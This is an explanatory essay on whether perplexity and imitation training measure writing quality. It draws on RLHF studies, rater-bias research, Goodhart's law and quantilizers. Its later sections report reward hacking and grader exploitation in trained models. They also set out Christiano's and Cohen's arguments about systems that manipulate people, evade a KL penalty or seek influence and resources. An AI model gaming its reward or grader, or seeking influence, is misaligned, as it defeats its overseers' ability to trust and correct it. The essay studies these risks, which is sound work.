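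Fluent human text can fool the two scores as well. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open CDLM*, a benchmark for diffusion language models, took passages from web pages and spoiled them in various ways. Each collection contained 512 texts of 1,024 tokens:

| Collection | Generative perplexity | Token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 15.14 | 5.443 |
| One passage copied 512 times | 6.43 | 5.735 |
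| Each text repeats its first half | 4.63 | 5.264 |
| Unrelated, highly predictable passages joined together | 11.51 | 5.596 |
| Mixture of repeated and stitched texts | 11.32 | 5.437 |

The mixture is the hardest to detect because it lowers perplexity by 25.3% and leaves entropy almost unchanged. It contains 205 texts that repeat themselves, with a perplexity of 4.14 and below-normal entropy. The other 307 texts jump between randomly chosen passages, for example from American football to image editing, and have a perplexity of 22.16 and above-normal entropy. The two deviations in entropy cancel out, but overall perplexity still falls because it is averaged over logarithms. The repetitive texts are 1.30 nats per token more predictable than the originals, which outweighs the larger number of stitched texts because those are only 0.38 nats less predictable.

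### Does the score fail without deliberate gaming?

A low perplexity can mislead even when nobody is trying to game the metric. Paneru (2026), in *Please Make it Sound like Human*, trained models to rewrite formal AI-generated passages in the style of the human originals. The human passages had a perplexity of 23.69 under GPT-2. Mistral 7B's rewrites scored 9.03, while BART-large, with about one seventeenth as many parameters, produced rewrites that scored 27.15, closer to the human figure.

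Mistral's rewrites had lower perplexity than both BART's and the human text, but they averaged 78 words where the originals had 51, and their lexical diversity was 0.51 compared with 0.78. BART-large matched the human lexical diversity almost exactly and came close on word length and ease of reading. For this task, how far a model's perplexity is from the human text's is more informative than whether it is higher or lower. Paneru did not ask readers which rewrites they preferred, and Mistral was trained only briefly, on a small share of its parameters, so the result is better evidence about perplexity as a measure than about the two models.

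Repetition also lowers perplexity when researchers alter a model's internal activity to steer what it writes about. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, found that perplexity did not reliably indicate how fluent such text was. The number of distinct words divided by the total number of words tracked fluency more closely. A language model scored the texts for fluency. To check its scores, the researchers rated 1,188 texts themselves without knowing which method had produced each one, and they agreed with the model on 1,004. Pletenev (2026), in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, describes a steered model whose perplexity was only 1.15 times its normal level, although one in ten of its texts had ended up repeating in a loop.

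Franca and Tong had nine evaluators compare pairs of 35-word openings from 12 trained systems and from real web text, which produced 300 usable judgments. Ranking the 12 systems by these judgments and by generative perplexity gives a rank correlation of about 0.66, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Franca and Tong report almost the same correlation, 0.67, between people and Nemotron, a large language model used as a judge. Both figures are rough because there were only a few dozen comparisons per system, and such short openings would hide most loops and changes of subject.

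Among systems that developers trained in earnest, those with lower generative perplexity tended to write text that people preferred. The main exception was CoBit-M, which had the lowest perplexity of the 12 systems but ranked ninth in reader preference. Without it, the correlation rises to about 0.89. Its texts were also unusually similar to one another, and running it for more refinement steps lowered its perplexity further but made its output less like human writing.

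## Is matching human text the same as achieving what writers aim at?

If a model's distribution matched human writing exactly, pure sampling from it would produce text as good as what people write. Readers who compared one of its texts with a person's text for the same prompt would choose each half the time.

That 50% is a useful benchmark. If readers choose another source over human text much more than half the time, they want something other than a random sample of human writing.

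### What perfect imitation would leave out

A model that matched human text perfectly would write badly as often as people do. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives this as one reason why maximising likelihood differs from producing good text, because the loss rewards a model for giving probability to every human example, including the poor ones.

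A well-chosen prompt can improve what a model writes. Suppose skilled writers produced 10% of the stories in a collection, and they are nine times as likely as other writers to use a certain opening. Given that opening, a perfect model of the collection would write like a skilled writer half the time. By the same reasoning, a request full of spelling mistakes probably comes from a careless writer, so a perfect model would tend to continue with more mistakes, even if the person who typed it wanted clean prose.

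The training text also consists of what people published, which may not have achieved what they wanted. Writers' aims, discarded drafts and readers' reactions affect the loss only as far as they show in the published words. A token in an advertisement that annoyed its readers counts as much in the loss as a token in a letter that achieved its writer's aim.

Finally, the loss gives every token the same weight, however much it matters to the reader. This makes no difference to a perfect model, but it affects which errors an imperfect one keeps. Suppose writers use "big" and "large" equally often in some context, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its extra loss at that word is

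0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223 nats

Suppose every writer would give the correct year for some event, and a model gives that year a probability of only 0.8. Its extra loss is ln(1/0.8), which is also 0.223 nats. Nobody would notice the first error, but this model gets the year wrong in one text out of five. Stiennon and colleagues also compare making up facts with choosing among synonyms.

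### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether training on human judgments could do better than imitation. They used 123,169 posts from Reddit, a discussion site where writers often add a one- or two-sentence summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The summaries in their collection were 24 to 48 tokens long.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" started with GPT-3-style models and trained them to predict the summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts. Paid workers then chose the better of two summaries in about 65,000 comparisons. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the summarising model was trained by reinforcement learning to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. A penalty kept the summarising model from moving too far from the version trained only to imitate people.

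Workers preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the posters, 43% of the time. For a preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, they preferred the model's summaries about 65% of the time, even after the team adjusted for their greater length, which accounted for about 5 percentage points of the model's lead.

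If judges ranked summaries with perfect consistency, the better of two human summaries would beat a third two thirds of the time, so 65% is roughly what a model would score by always picking the better of two human attempts. Real judges are inconsistent, which pulls such percentages towards 50%, so the true advantage is probably larger.

However, the workers judged how well a summary would inform someone who couldn't read the post, whereas Reddit users write for people who have the whole post in front of them. In one example, a man asks for advice before his first ever date, a trip to the beach. In his own summary, he calls it his first date "after 3 years in a relationship" and adds that he is terrified. The preference-trained model's summary includes that it is his first ever date and that he wants tips on what to do and bring. The experiment is therefore good evidence that human text can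 fail to meet a reader's goal, but weaker evidence that the model could write better summaries than people who were trying to meet that goal.

The same problem affects a widely used collection of news summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that workers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written summary that came with it.

Likelihood was also a poor measure of the quality of finished summaries. When workers compared two summaries from the preference-trained models, the imitation-trained model gave the preferred summary a higher probability at most half the time. The reward models scored the preferred summary higher 62% of the time.

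Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equally expensive set of excellent human summaries, so they couldn't say whether imitating better examples would have worked as well. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) suggests that better examples do help. A model trained on summaries that had been revised using written human feedback won 51% of comparisons against human summaries, while a model trained on the unrevised summaries won 44%. Each figure is uncertain by about 5 points, so the gap may not be real, but the first model also won 57% of direct comparisons with the second.

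### A small model against one 100 times larger

Two years later, OpenAI applied the same approach to requests of all kinds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model, with a family of models called InstructGPT. Most of the prompts came from people trying out OpenAI's models.

The team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The team used these answers for ordinary next-token training. The contractors then ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, the team used the reward model for reinforcement learning on a further 31,000 prompts.

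The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

Much of this gap arises because predicting a web page differs from following an instruction, and it has little to do with the quality of GPT-3's prose. One of the paper's sample prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. On a web page, the next words might be five ideas, a second question, or a comment from another user. A model that predicted web pages perfectly would produce each as often as web pages do. Ouyang and colleagues call the next-token objective "misaligned" for this reason.

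Human raters preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples that made it better at following instructions. A good part of the original gap therefore came from GPT-3 having too little information about what kind of text to write. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model still beat GPT-3 with this prompt.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rankings, because InstructGPT was also trained to imitate answers that the contractors wrote for that purpose. The result also reflects the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, but they were doing the same job under similar conditions.

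### When next-token training changed the verdict

Besides using preference training, developers can move a model away from average human text by changing which text it imitates. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested this with literary prose.

In the study, 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes, most of them master of fine arts (MFA) candidates, wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which contained 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen in the passage.

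For 30 living authors, the team also bought the complete works as e-books and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described the content of each excerpt, and the team trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to produce the excerpt from its description. They left out the original passages they had based the writing tasks on. The training was ordinary next-token training and used no ratings.

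The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the machine's:

| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| MFA writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| MFA writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |
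| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The paper reports odds ratios, which make the differences look larger than these percentages do. Its ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine's passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which is the same as squaring the ordinary odds. A choice rate of 58% therefore gives (0.58/0.42)², or about 1.9. The first column of percentages comes from reversing this calculation on the published ratios, and the second contains the paper's own estimates.

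The companion paper *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports larger margins for the same experts. They preferred human writing to the prompted models' writing in 82.7% of cases, but preferred fine-tuned GPT-4o's writing to human writing in 62%. Each verdict is the majority vote of three experts, which makes a moderate preference look larger. If three independent judges each choose the human passage 73.5% of the time, the majority chooses it about 83% of the time.

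The two conditions also differ in more than training, since the prompted results combine three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuned results cover only GPT-4o and 30 authors. Even so, the change is large and consistent. For 28 of the 30 authors, readers chose the fine-tuned models' passages as better written more than half the time, and the size of an author's collected works made little difference.

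Fine-tuning may have removed habits that experts disliked. An automatic detector identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts tended to like passages less when the detector rated them more machine-like. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that link, so most of it had some other explanation. After fine-tuning, the contribution of clichés was indistinguishable from zero.

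Training used the same loss on the authors' sentences as on web text, so next-token training can favour good writing if the examples are good. But GPT-4o had already been through preference training, and nobody repeated the experiment with a base model. The result shows what imitation can add to a preference-trained model, but not that imitation alone would be enough.

A perfect imitator of Han Kang would tie with her if judges compared their writing. The experiment didn't test whether the fine-tuned models come close to that, because the judges compared the models' writing with imitations by less established writers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon say they left out the original passages because judges might have recognised them or found them online.

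### Other comparisons with human prose

Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz in the *New York Times* in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and machine-written passages and chose the machine's 54% of the time. That is close to the 50% expected from perfect imitation, but a model can also reach 50% by writing better than people in some ways and worse in others, or by writing in a way that some readers prefer and others don't.

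*LLM or Human?* (2026) compared three versions of research abstracts. Readers chose human abstracts edited by a language model 45% of the time, and unedited human abstracts and fully generated ones 27–28% of the time each. Some readers praised the edited versions for combining clarity with technical depth. But the preference came mainly from the group that had information about who wrote each version, so ideas about how people and machines should work together may have influenced it.

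The clearest split between different kinds of quality comes from poetry. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 with two versions that had gone through instruction and preference training. Each wrote five four-line poems on each of four everyday subjects. In 720 comparisons, crowdworkers judged which poem was more original, which was more pleasant, or which they preferred:

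| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's chat version | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu 3 (another preference-trained version) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model wrote the most original poem on each of the four subjects, but its poems had the lowest median rank for preference. Across poems, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. These figures are rough because there were only four subjects, with fifteen poems on each. Still, a poet who wants to be original would choose a different model from a developer who trains on crowdworkers' preferences.

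### Ratings are a proxy too

Human ratings, which researchers use to show that prediction loss is an imperfect substitute for what writers aim at, are imperfect substitutes too. One limitation is that the rated passages are short. Those in the likelihood-trap study had 30 tokens, the Reddit summaries fewer than 48, and the literary passages at most 450 words. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that excerpts of this length may not reflect plot, character development or structure.

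Readers also disagree about which text is better. When general readers compared passages by prompted models and by writers, their Fleiss's kappa for which were better written was only 0.08. Two readers would choose the same passage about 55% of the time, compared with 51% by chance. Experts agreed more, with a kappa of 0.41, and the crowdworkers in the likelihood-trap study fell in between. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that only about a quarter of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the texts. Reaching good agreement would take about nine times as many ratings.

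Collecting more ratings can average out random disagreement, but it doesn't determine whose standards should count. In written explanations, Chakrabarty and Dhillon's general readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a passage was to follow, while the experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. A novelist who cares about voice could lose general readers' votes by making choices that experts admire.

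Some influences on ratings have little to do with quality. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that votes can reflect an answer's style, its opening words, flattery of the user or how quickly it appeared. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that a confident tone may make false statements seem true, and that complex language may make a writer seem knowledgeable.

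A reward model adds another step between the training target and the goal. Stiennon and colleagues trained several models to maximise a reward model's scores, some more strongly than others. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, people liked the summaries less even though the predicted score kept rising, and eventually summaries with higher scores tended to be worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable when people optimise it.

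Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, which can introduce a bias towards machine-written text. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a language model scored human and machine-written stories on 11 dimensions, without being told the source. Unlike the human judges, the model systematically favoured machine-written stories. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite evidence that this apparent self-preference is part of a wider bias towards high-likelihood text in language models used as graders.

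### Do people favour familiar wording?

People may have a similar preference, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. (This is not the team that studied the likelihood trap.) They base the idea on psychological research suggesting that people like things more when they have seen them before, and that text seems truer and better when it is easy to process.

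They model the reward for a text as its true usefulness plus a bonus for being probable under the base model q:

r(x) = r_true(x) + α ln q(x)

Here α measures the strength of the bias, and the equation leaves out a noise term. To estimate α, the team used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. People tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

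This is strong evidence that raters prefer more probable answers, but it doesn't prove that they are biased. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation or completeness, and the better-written one may also be more probable. Some of α may therefore measure real quality that the correctness ratings missed.

Either way, preference training can turn a small preference for probable text into a large loss of variety. Substituting this reward into the formula that Tan and colleagues used for ideal preference training gives

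ln q₊(x) = (1 + α/β) ln q(x) + r_true(x)/β − ln Z

where β again sets how closely the trained model q₊ stays to the base model, and Z rescales the probabilities. Among equally useful texts, training therefore sharpens the distribution over whole texts, raising each probability to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose a base model knows four equally funny jokes about coffee:

| Joke | Base model | After training, α = β | After training, α = 4β |
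|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 53% | 79% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 19% |
| C | 20% | 13% | 2% |
| D | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |

If β is small, even a slight preference among raters for joke A, the familiar one, is enough to produce this effect. The HelpSteer estimates can't show how strong the effect is in practice, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text.

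Measurements of preference-trained models show a loss of variety. West and Potts asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7. The preference-trained versions chose 7 much more often, and Meta's chat version chose it most of the time.

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found a similar trade-off on open-ended requests. Across ten answers per prompt, the base version of Llama 3 8B was 3.15 times as diverse as the preference-trained version, which had a quality score 5.95 times as high. The quality scores came from a reward model, so they may reflect the same preference for familiar text.

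Typicality bias is probably not the only cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes one study in which training on example answers preserved variety and training on preferences reduced it, which is consistent with typicality bias. But another study it describes traced a recurring story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the data used for one open model's later training. A narrow set of examples can therefore make a model's stories more alike even if raters have no bias.

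Much of the variety seems to remain in the model. *Verbalized Sampling* describes a method that asks a chatbot for several answers along with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee instead of one. In creative writing, this produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those requested one at a time, and it recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity without further training.

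## Do these findings show that imitation shares the bias toward measurable goals?

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning will make people much better at achieving goals they can easily measure, at the expense of goals they can't. For example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. They can also build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for actions that lead to a vote. But trial and error can't help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly score the attempts.

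Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported life satisfaction and helping them live well. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search through an enormous number of strategies. He expects people to train systems on proxies that work for a while and then fail. For example, a system trained to reduce complaints about the police could suppress them.

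Imitation seems to avoid this problem, because nobody has to score any outcomes. If thoughtful friends had written Bob letters of advice, a model could learn to write similar letters without anyone measuring whether the advice helped him. Imitation is also more common than it may seem. Christiano (2016) noted in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators.

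Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that training an imitator directs powerful optimisation at the safe target of being indistinguishable from people. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did would be imitating people very poorly. But their claim is about human extinction, and a model that poses no such risk could still write badly.

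One objection is that prediction loss is also a score, and is very easy to compute. If searching for good scores causes the bias toward measurable goals, imitation may share that bias.

### The objection in steps

The objection combines claims that people usually make separately:

1. Training searches through possible models and keeps changes that improve a score.
2. The score has to be cheap, because a computer must calculate it billions of times. Prediction loss meets this requirement.
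3. A low loss is not the same thing as good writing.
4. The harder a search pushes on a score that differs from the goal, the further the result ends up from the goal.
5. Training on prediction loss therefore favours what the loss measures over what writers and readers want.

Developers almost certainly find their models by search. In a discussion of *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information*, one participant saw hope in designing AI systems directly, as engineers do in other fields, but wrote that search works much better for now.

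Computing the loss is also much cheaper than collecting human judgments. OpenAI's summarisation project paid for about 65,000 comparisons, whereas a computer could score each of the 40 billion words in Meena's training text without human raters. Zhang and colleagues accept that the loss differs from the goal when they call imitation a proxy for quality.

The fourth step is the doubtful one. It holds for many scores that a model can keep raising, but the loss works differently.

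### Why matching differs from maximising

A model can keep increasing its average reward by moving probability toward the highest-scoring texts until it produces nothing else. Prediction loss, by contrast, is lowest only when the model's distribution equals the human one. From there, moving probability toward any kind of text, even the most probable, raises the loss.

Suppose people answer a question in three ways, and raters are too impressed by confidence:

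| Kind of answer | Share of human answers | Rating | Real usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but hesitant | 50% | 6 | 8 |
| Correct and confident | 49% | 8 | 9 |
| Wrong but very confident | 1% | 9 | 1 |

Ratings are a reasonable guide to these human answers, with a correlation of 0.38 between rating and usefulness. A perfect imitator would produce the three kinds in the same proportions as people. As before, ideal preference training multiplies each share by e^(r/β) and rescales the results, and a smaller β pushes harder on the rating r:

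| Training | Average rating | Average usefulness | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.0 | 8.4 | 1% |
| β = 1 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 5% |
| β = 0.25 | 8.5 | 4.8 | 53% |
| β = 0.1 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 99.8% |

A little training on the ratings helps, because most confident answers are correct. Further training keeps raising the ratings but makes the answers useless. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as this pattern, in which a proxy correlates with the true reward under a starting policy, but optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below that policy's level.

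*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect using one artificial reward as the goal and a simpler one as the proxy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that the goal reward in this experiment rose and then fell, roughly along a parabola.

Lowering the prediction loss does the opposite, in the sense that it limits how far the model's writing can be from human writing. If Q is the average quality of a text on a scale from 0 to 1, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives

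|Q(q) − Q(p)| ≤ √(KL(p ‖ q)/2)

where p is the human distribution, q is the model under pure sampling, and the KL divergence is the total for a whole text. If the divergence is 0.02 nats, the model's average quality is within 0.1 of the human average, whatever readers mean by quality. Nobody needs to be able to measure quality for this to hold.

The guarantee is weak in practice. For a 1,000-token text, 0.02 nats is 0.00002 per token, and the inequality gives no useful limit once the total exceeds 2 nats. Quality can also fall temporarily while the loss improves. But the limit gets tighter as the loss approaches its minimum, and a reward that differs from the goal has no similar guarantee.

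A model in ordinary next-token training also can't change the text it has to predict, because people have already written it. In Christiano's examples, by contrast, a system that aims to reduce complaints can act on the people who complain, and one that aims for votes can manipulate voters. Imitation's advantage here weakens if a model's output ends up on the web and developers train later models on it.

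### Goodhart's law in decoding

The likelihood trap doesn't support the objection, because it appears when a decoder uses likelihood as a search target. It is still a good example of what Christiano fears.

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original observation in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimising a measure can fail, all of which have parallels in generated text:

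| Type | How the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | It equals the goal plus noise, so the highest scores are partly luck | Choosing the solution with the lowest perplexity |
| Extremal | Its relationship to the goal changes at extreme values | The likelihood trap |
| Causal | It goes along with the goal but doesn't cause it | Making answers longer to improve them |
| Adversarial | Someone manipulates it | Listing common tokens repeatedly to lower generative perplexity |

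*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses answer length as an example. Informative answers may be longer and better, so a reward model learns to favour long answers. Selecting answers with high reward model scores then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional type with a basketball team that chooses players by height alone. Height is a useful but imperfect sign of ability, and a coach who knows how imperfect it is can allow for that. The extremal type is harder to anticipate because the relationship between the measure and the goal changes sharply outside the familiar range. *Embedded Agency* notes that typical outputs avoid this problem. Pure sampling from a good model produces typical outputs, while searching for the most probable text produces atypical ones.

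The harm the search does depends on how often the measure is badly wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where optimizing a measure too hard is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are (the tail of the gap's distribution).

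Suppose quality and error both follow bell curves with the same spread, and the score is their sum. On average, half of a high score comes from real quality, so choosing high scores still helps. But if one text in 1,000 has an error a hundred times the usual size, the highest-scoring of several thousand texts will almost certainly be one of those, and its quality will be ordinary. If such errors occur mainly in bad texts, choosing the highest score is worse than choosing at random. GPT-2's loops are an example, because repetition makes them both probable and unpleasant to read.

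### Choosing the most probable of many samples

Zhang and colleagues' figure of 0.5% shows how quickly selection can turn a rare problem into a common one. If each sample has a 0.5% chance of being more probable than the turning point, the most probable of n samples is past it whenever at least one of them is. The chance of this is

1 − 0.995^n

This gives 4.9% for 10 samples, 39% for 100 and 99% for 1,000. The model and its loss are the same in every case.

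Meena's developers saw a decline of this kind when they chose the most probable of 400 replies instead of 20. If 0.5% of replies were past the turning point, the chance that the most probable one was past it would rise from 9.5% to 87%. The rate for Meena is unknown, so these numbers only illustrate how such a decline could happen. The figure is rough even for GPT-2, since it varies between prompts, and texts just past the turning point are only slightly worse than those at the peak.

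Selecting less aggressively can limit this effect. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers for this purpose. According to MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015), a quantilizer starts with a distribution γ over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by how well they are expected to achieve the goal, keeps the top fraction, and chooses from that fraction at random according to γ.

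A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% of γ makes each remaining action ten times as likely as before and rules out the rest. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of drawing from γ, for any measure of harm that can't be negative. With the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. These limits hold even if nobody knows how harmful each action is, and Taylor shows that no other strategy with the same guarantee does better on the chosen goal.

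Choosing the best of n samples has a similar limit. A text can win only if it is among the samples, so its probability rises by a factor of at most n. The table compares the two methods when both rank texts by likelihood and 0.5% of the model's samples are past the turning point:

| Samples | Most probable sample is past the turning point | Fraction a quantilizer keeps | Its choice is past the turning point |
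|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | All | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | Top 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 39% | Top 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99% | Top 0.1% | 100% |

A quantilizer offers no protection when it selects too strongly for the wrong thing, but its user can choose the fraction in advance and knows the worst case.

Nucleus sampling applies the same idea to single tokens. With p = 0.9, it multiplies the probability of any token by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Over 200 tokens, that limit grows to (1/0.9)^200, or about 1.4 billion, so it barely constrains the probability of a whole text. MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend heavily on the choice of γ. If γ imitates people but produces junk 1% of the time, the top 1% could consist entirely of junk.

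### What the loss favours when a model lacks knowledge

Poor samples are better evidence for the objection, because sampling doesn't search for probable text. Adding 1% junk to a model's output distribution raises its loss by only 0.01 nats, so the loss determines which errors remain in an imperfect model, and readers may mind those errors very much.

A lack of knowledge shows the problem most clearly. Suppose 95% of writers who describe a certain event give the correct year and 5% leave it out. A model knows only that the event happened in one of ten years. These are its expected losses at that point under three conditions, averaging over which year is correct:

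| Model | Loss (nats) | Correct year | Wrong year | No year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know, usually gives a year | 2.39 | 9.5% | 85.5% | 5% |
| Doesn't know, usually leaves it out | 4.38 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Knows the year | 0.20 | 95% | 0% | 5% |

Most readers would prefer the second model, but the first has a much lower loss. The first model gives a year as often as writers do, even though it lacks the knowledge they had. The text rarely shows that the writers would have left out the year if they hadn't known it. So when a model has limited knowledge, training it to minimise the loss can favour the appearance of knowledge over honesty.

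This looks like the bias that Christiano describes, but here more optimisation counteracts it, because learning the correct year lowers the loss further and removes the false answers. However, many facts are too rare or too hard to learn, so real models may stay in the first row for those facts.

Some of the loops in distilled reasoning models come from a similar problem. The loss leads the student model to spread its probability across hard steps it can't tell apart, and greedy decoding turns this into a loop. Empty translations are weaker evidence against the loss, because even a perfect model's most likely output can be bad when its training text contains a little noise.

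### When another optimiser starts from the imitator

After training a model to imitate, developers usually train it further for higher rewards, often with a penalty for moving away from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues argue that an imitator's rare errors can become a serious problem at this stage.

The argument depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Low prediction loss keeps KL(human ‖ imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(new model ‖ imitator) small. Neither limits KL(new model ‖ human). Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator takes it 1% of the time:

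| Imitator's rate | Extra prediction loss (nats) | Penalty for always taking the action (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

Making the imitator 10,000 times more accurate only triples the penalty. The new model will still always take the action if doing so earns enough reward. A penalty based on the true human distribution would be infinite, but nobody has that distribution.

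Cohen and colleagues show that more training text may not solve this. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every explanation it could compute for people's behaviour and favours simple ones. One explanation is that people will act as usual even in a situation that has never occurred before. Another is that they will act as usual until such a situation arises and then do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit all past behaviour equally well, so the imitator can't rule out the second.

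If the second explanation takes 20 more bits to describe than the first, the ideal imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight. A new model could then follow the reward-seeking plan for a total penalty of about 14 nats, no matter how long it continues. More data helps only by making it harder to find simple situations that have never occurred before, and the proof shows that this happens extremely slowly.

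Nobody can run the ideal imitator, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show exactly this failure. They tested parts of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. The model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and reinforcement learning exploited this despite the penalty. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a case in which the KL penalty did prevent a model from exploiting flaws in the grader that scored its answers. The model never exploited these flaws before reinforcement learning, and training without a penalty raised the rate to 49.8%. A strong enough penalty brought the rate back to zero, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of where it had started, so most of the benefit of training was lost. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human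 Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects leave the penalty out.

The reward causes the harm in these cases, so they don't show that imitation alone favours measurable goals, though they do show that an imitator can't fully protect against a later search. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do. In theory this avoids the problem, but testing it would require a practical approximation.

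### Could training find a model with other aims?

Christiano's post also contains an argument that doesn't depend on what the score measures. Training keeps any model that performs well, and a model that seeks influence might perform well because doing so helps it gain influence. It would have the same loss as a model that simply predicts text, as long as both gave the same probabilities during training.

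In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger raises a similar concern about imitation. A model that copies human decisions may learn an approximation of how people plan, and that approximation could be dangerous. For example, people plan over a limited period, but the model might learn to plan without that limit.

Cohen and Hutter respond to six arguments of this kind. One, which they attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, treats low prediction loss as a goal that part of the model might pursue. The argument is that predicting people well requires choosing what to think about, so the model may contain a part that makes those choices in order to predict accurately. That part might then infer that it could predict better if it controlled more of the world's resources.

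Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part's decisions have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. Assuming that they affect nothing else explains all the part's experience, and is simpler than assuming that they also affect the outside world. The part would therefore have no reason to think it could seize resources. This reply depends on how advanced models would form beliefs about their own actions, and the experiments on decoding, loops and readers' ratings provide no evidence about that.

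### The aims that reach the training text

People preferred a model's summaries to those written by Reddit users, which is evidence that the developers chose weak examples to imitate, not that imitation is a flawed method. The same loss can favour good writing when the examples are better, as when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on acclaimed authors.

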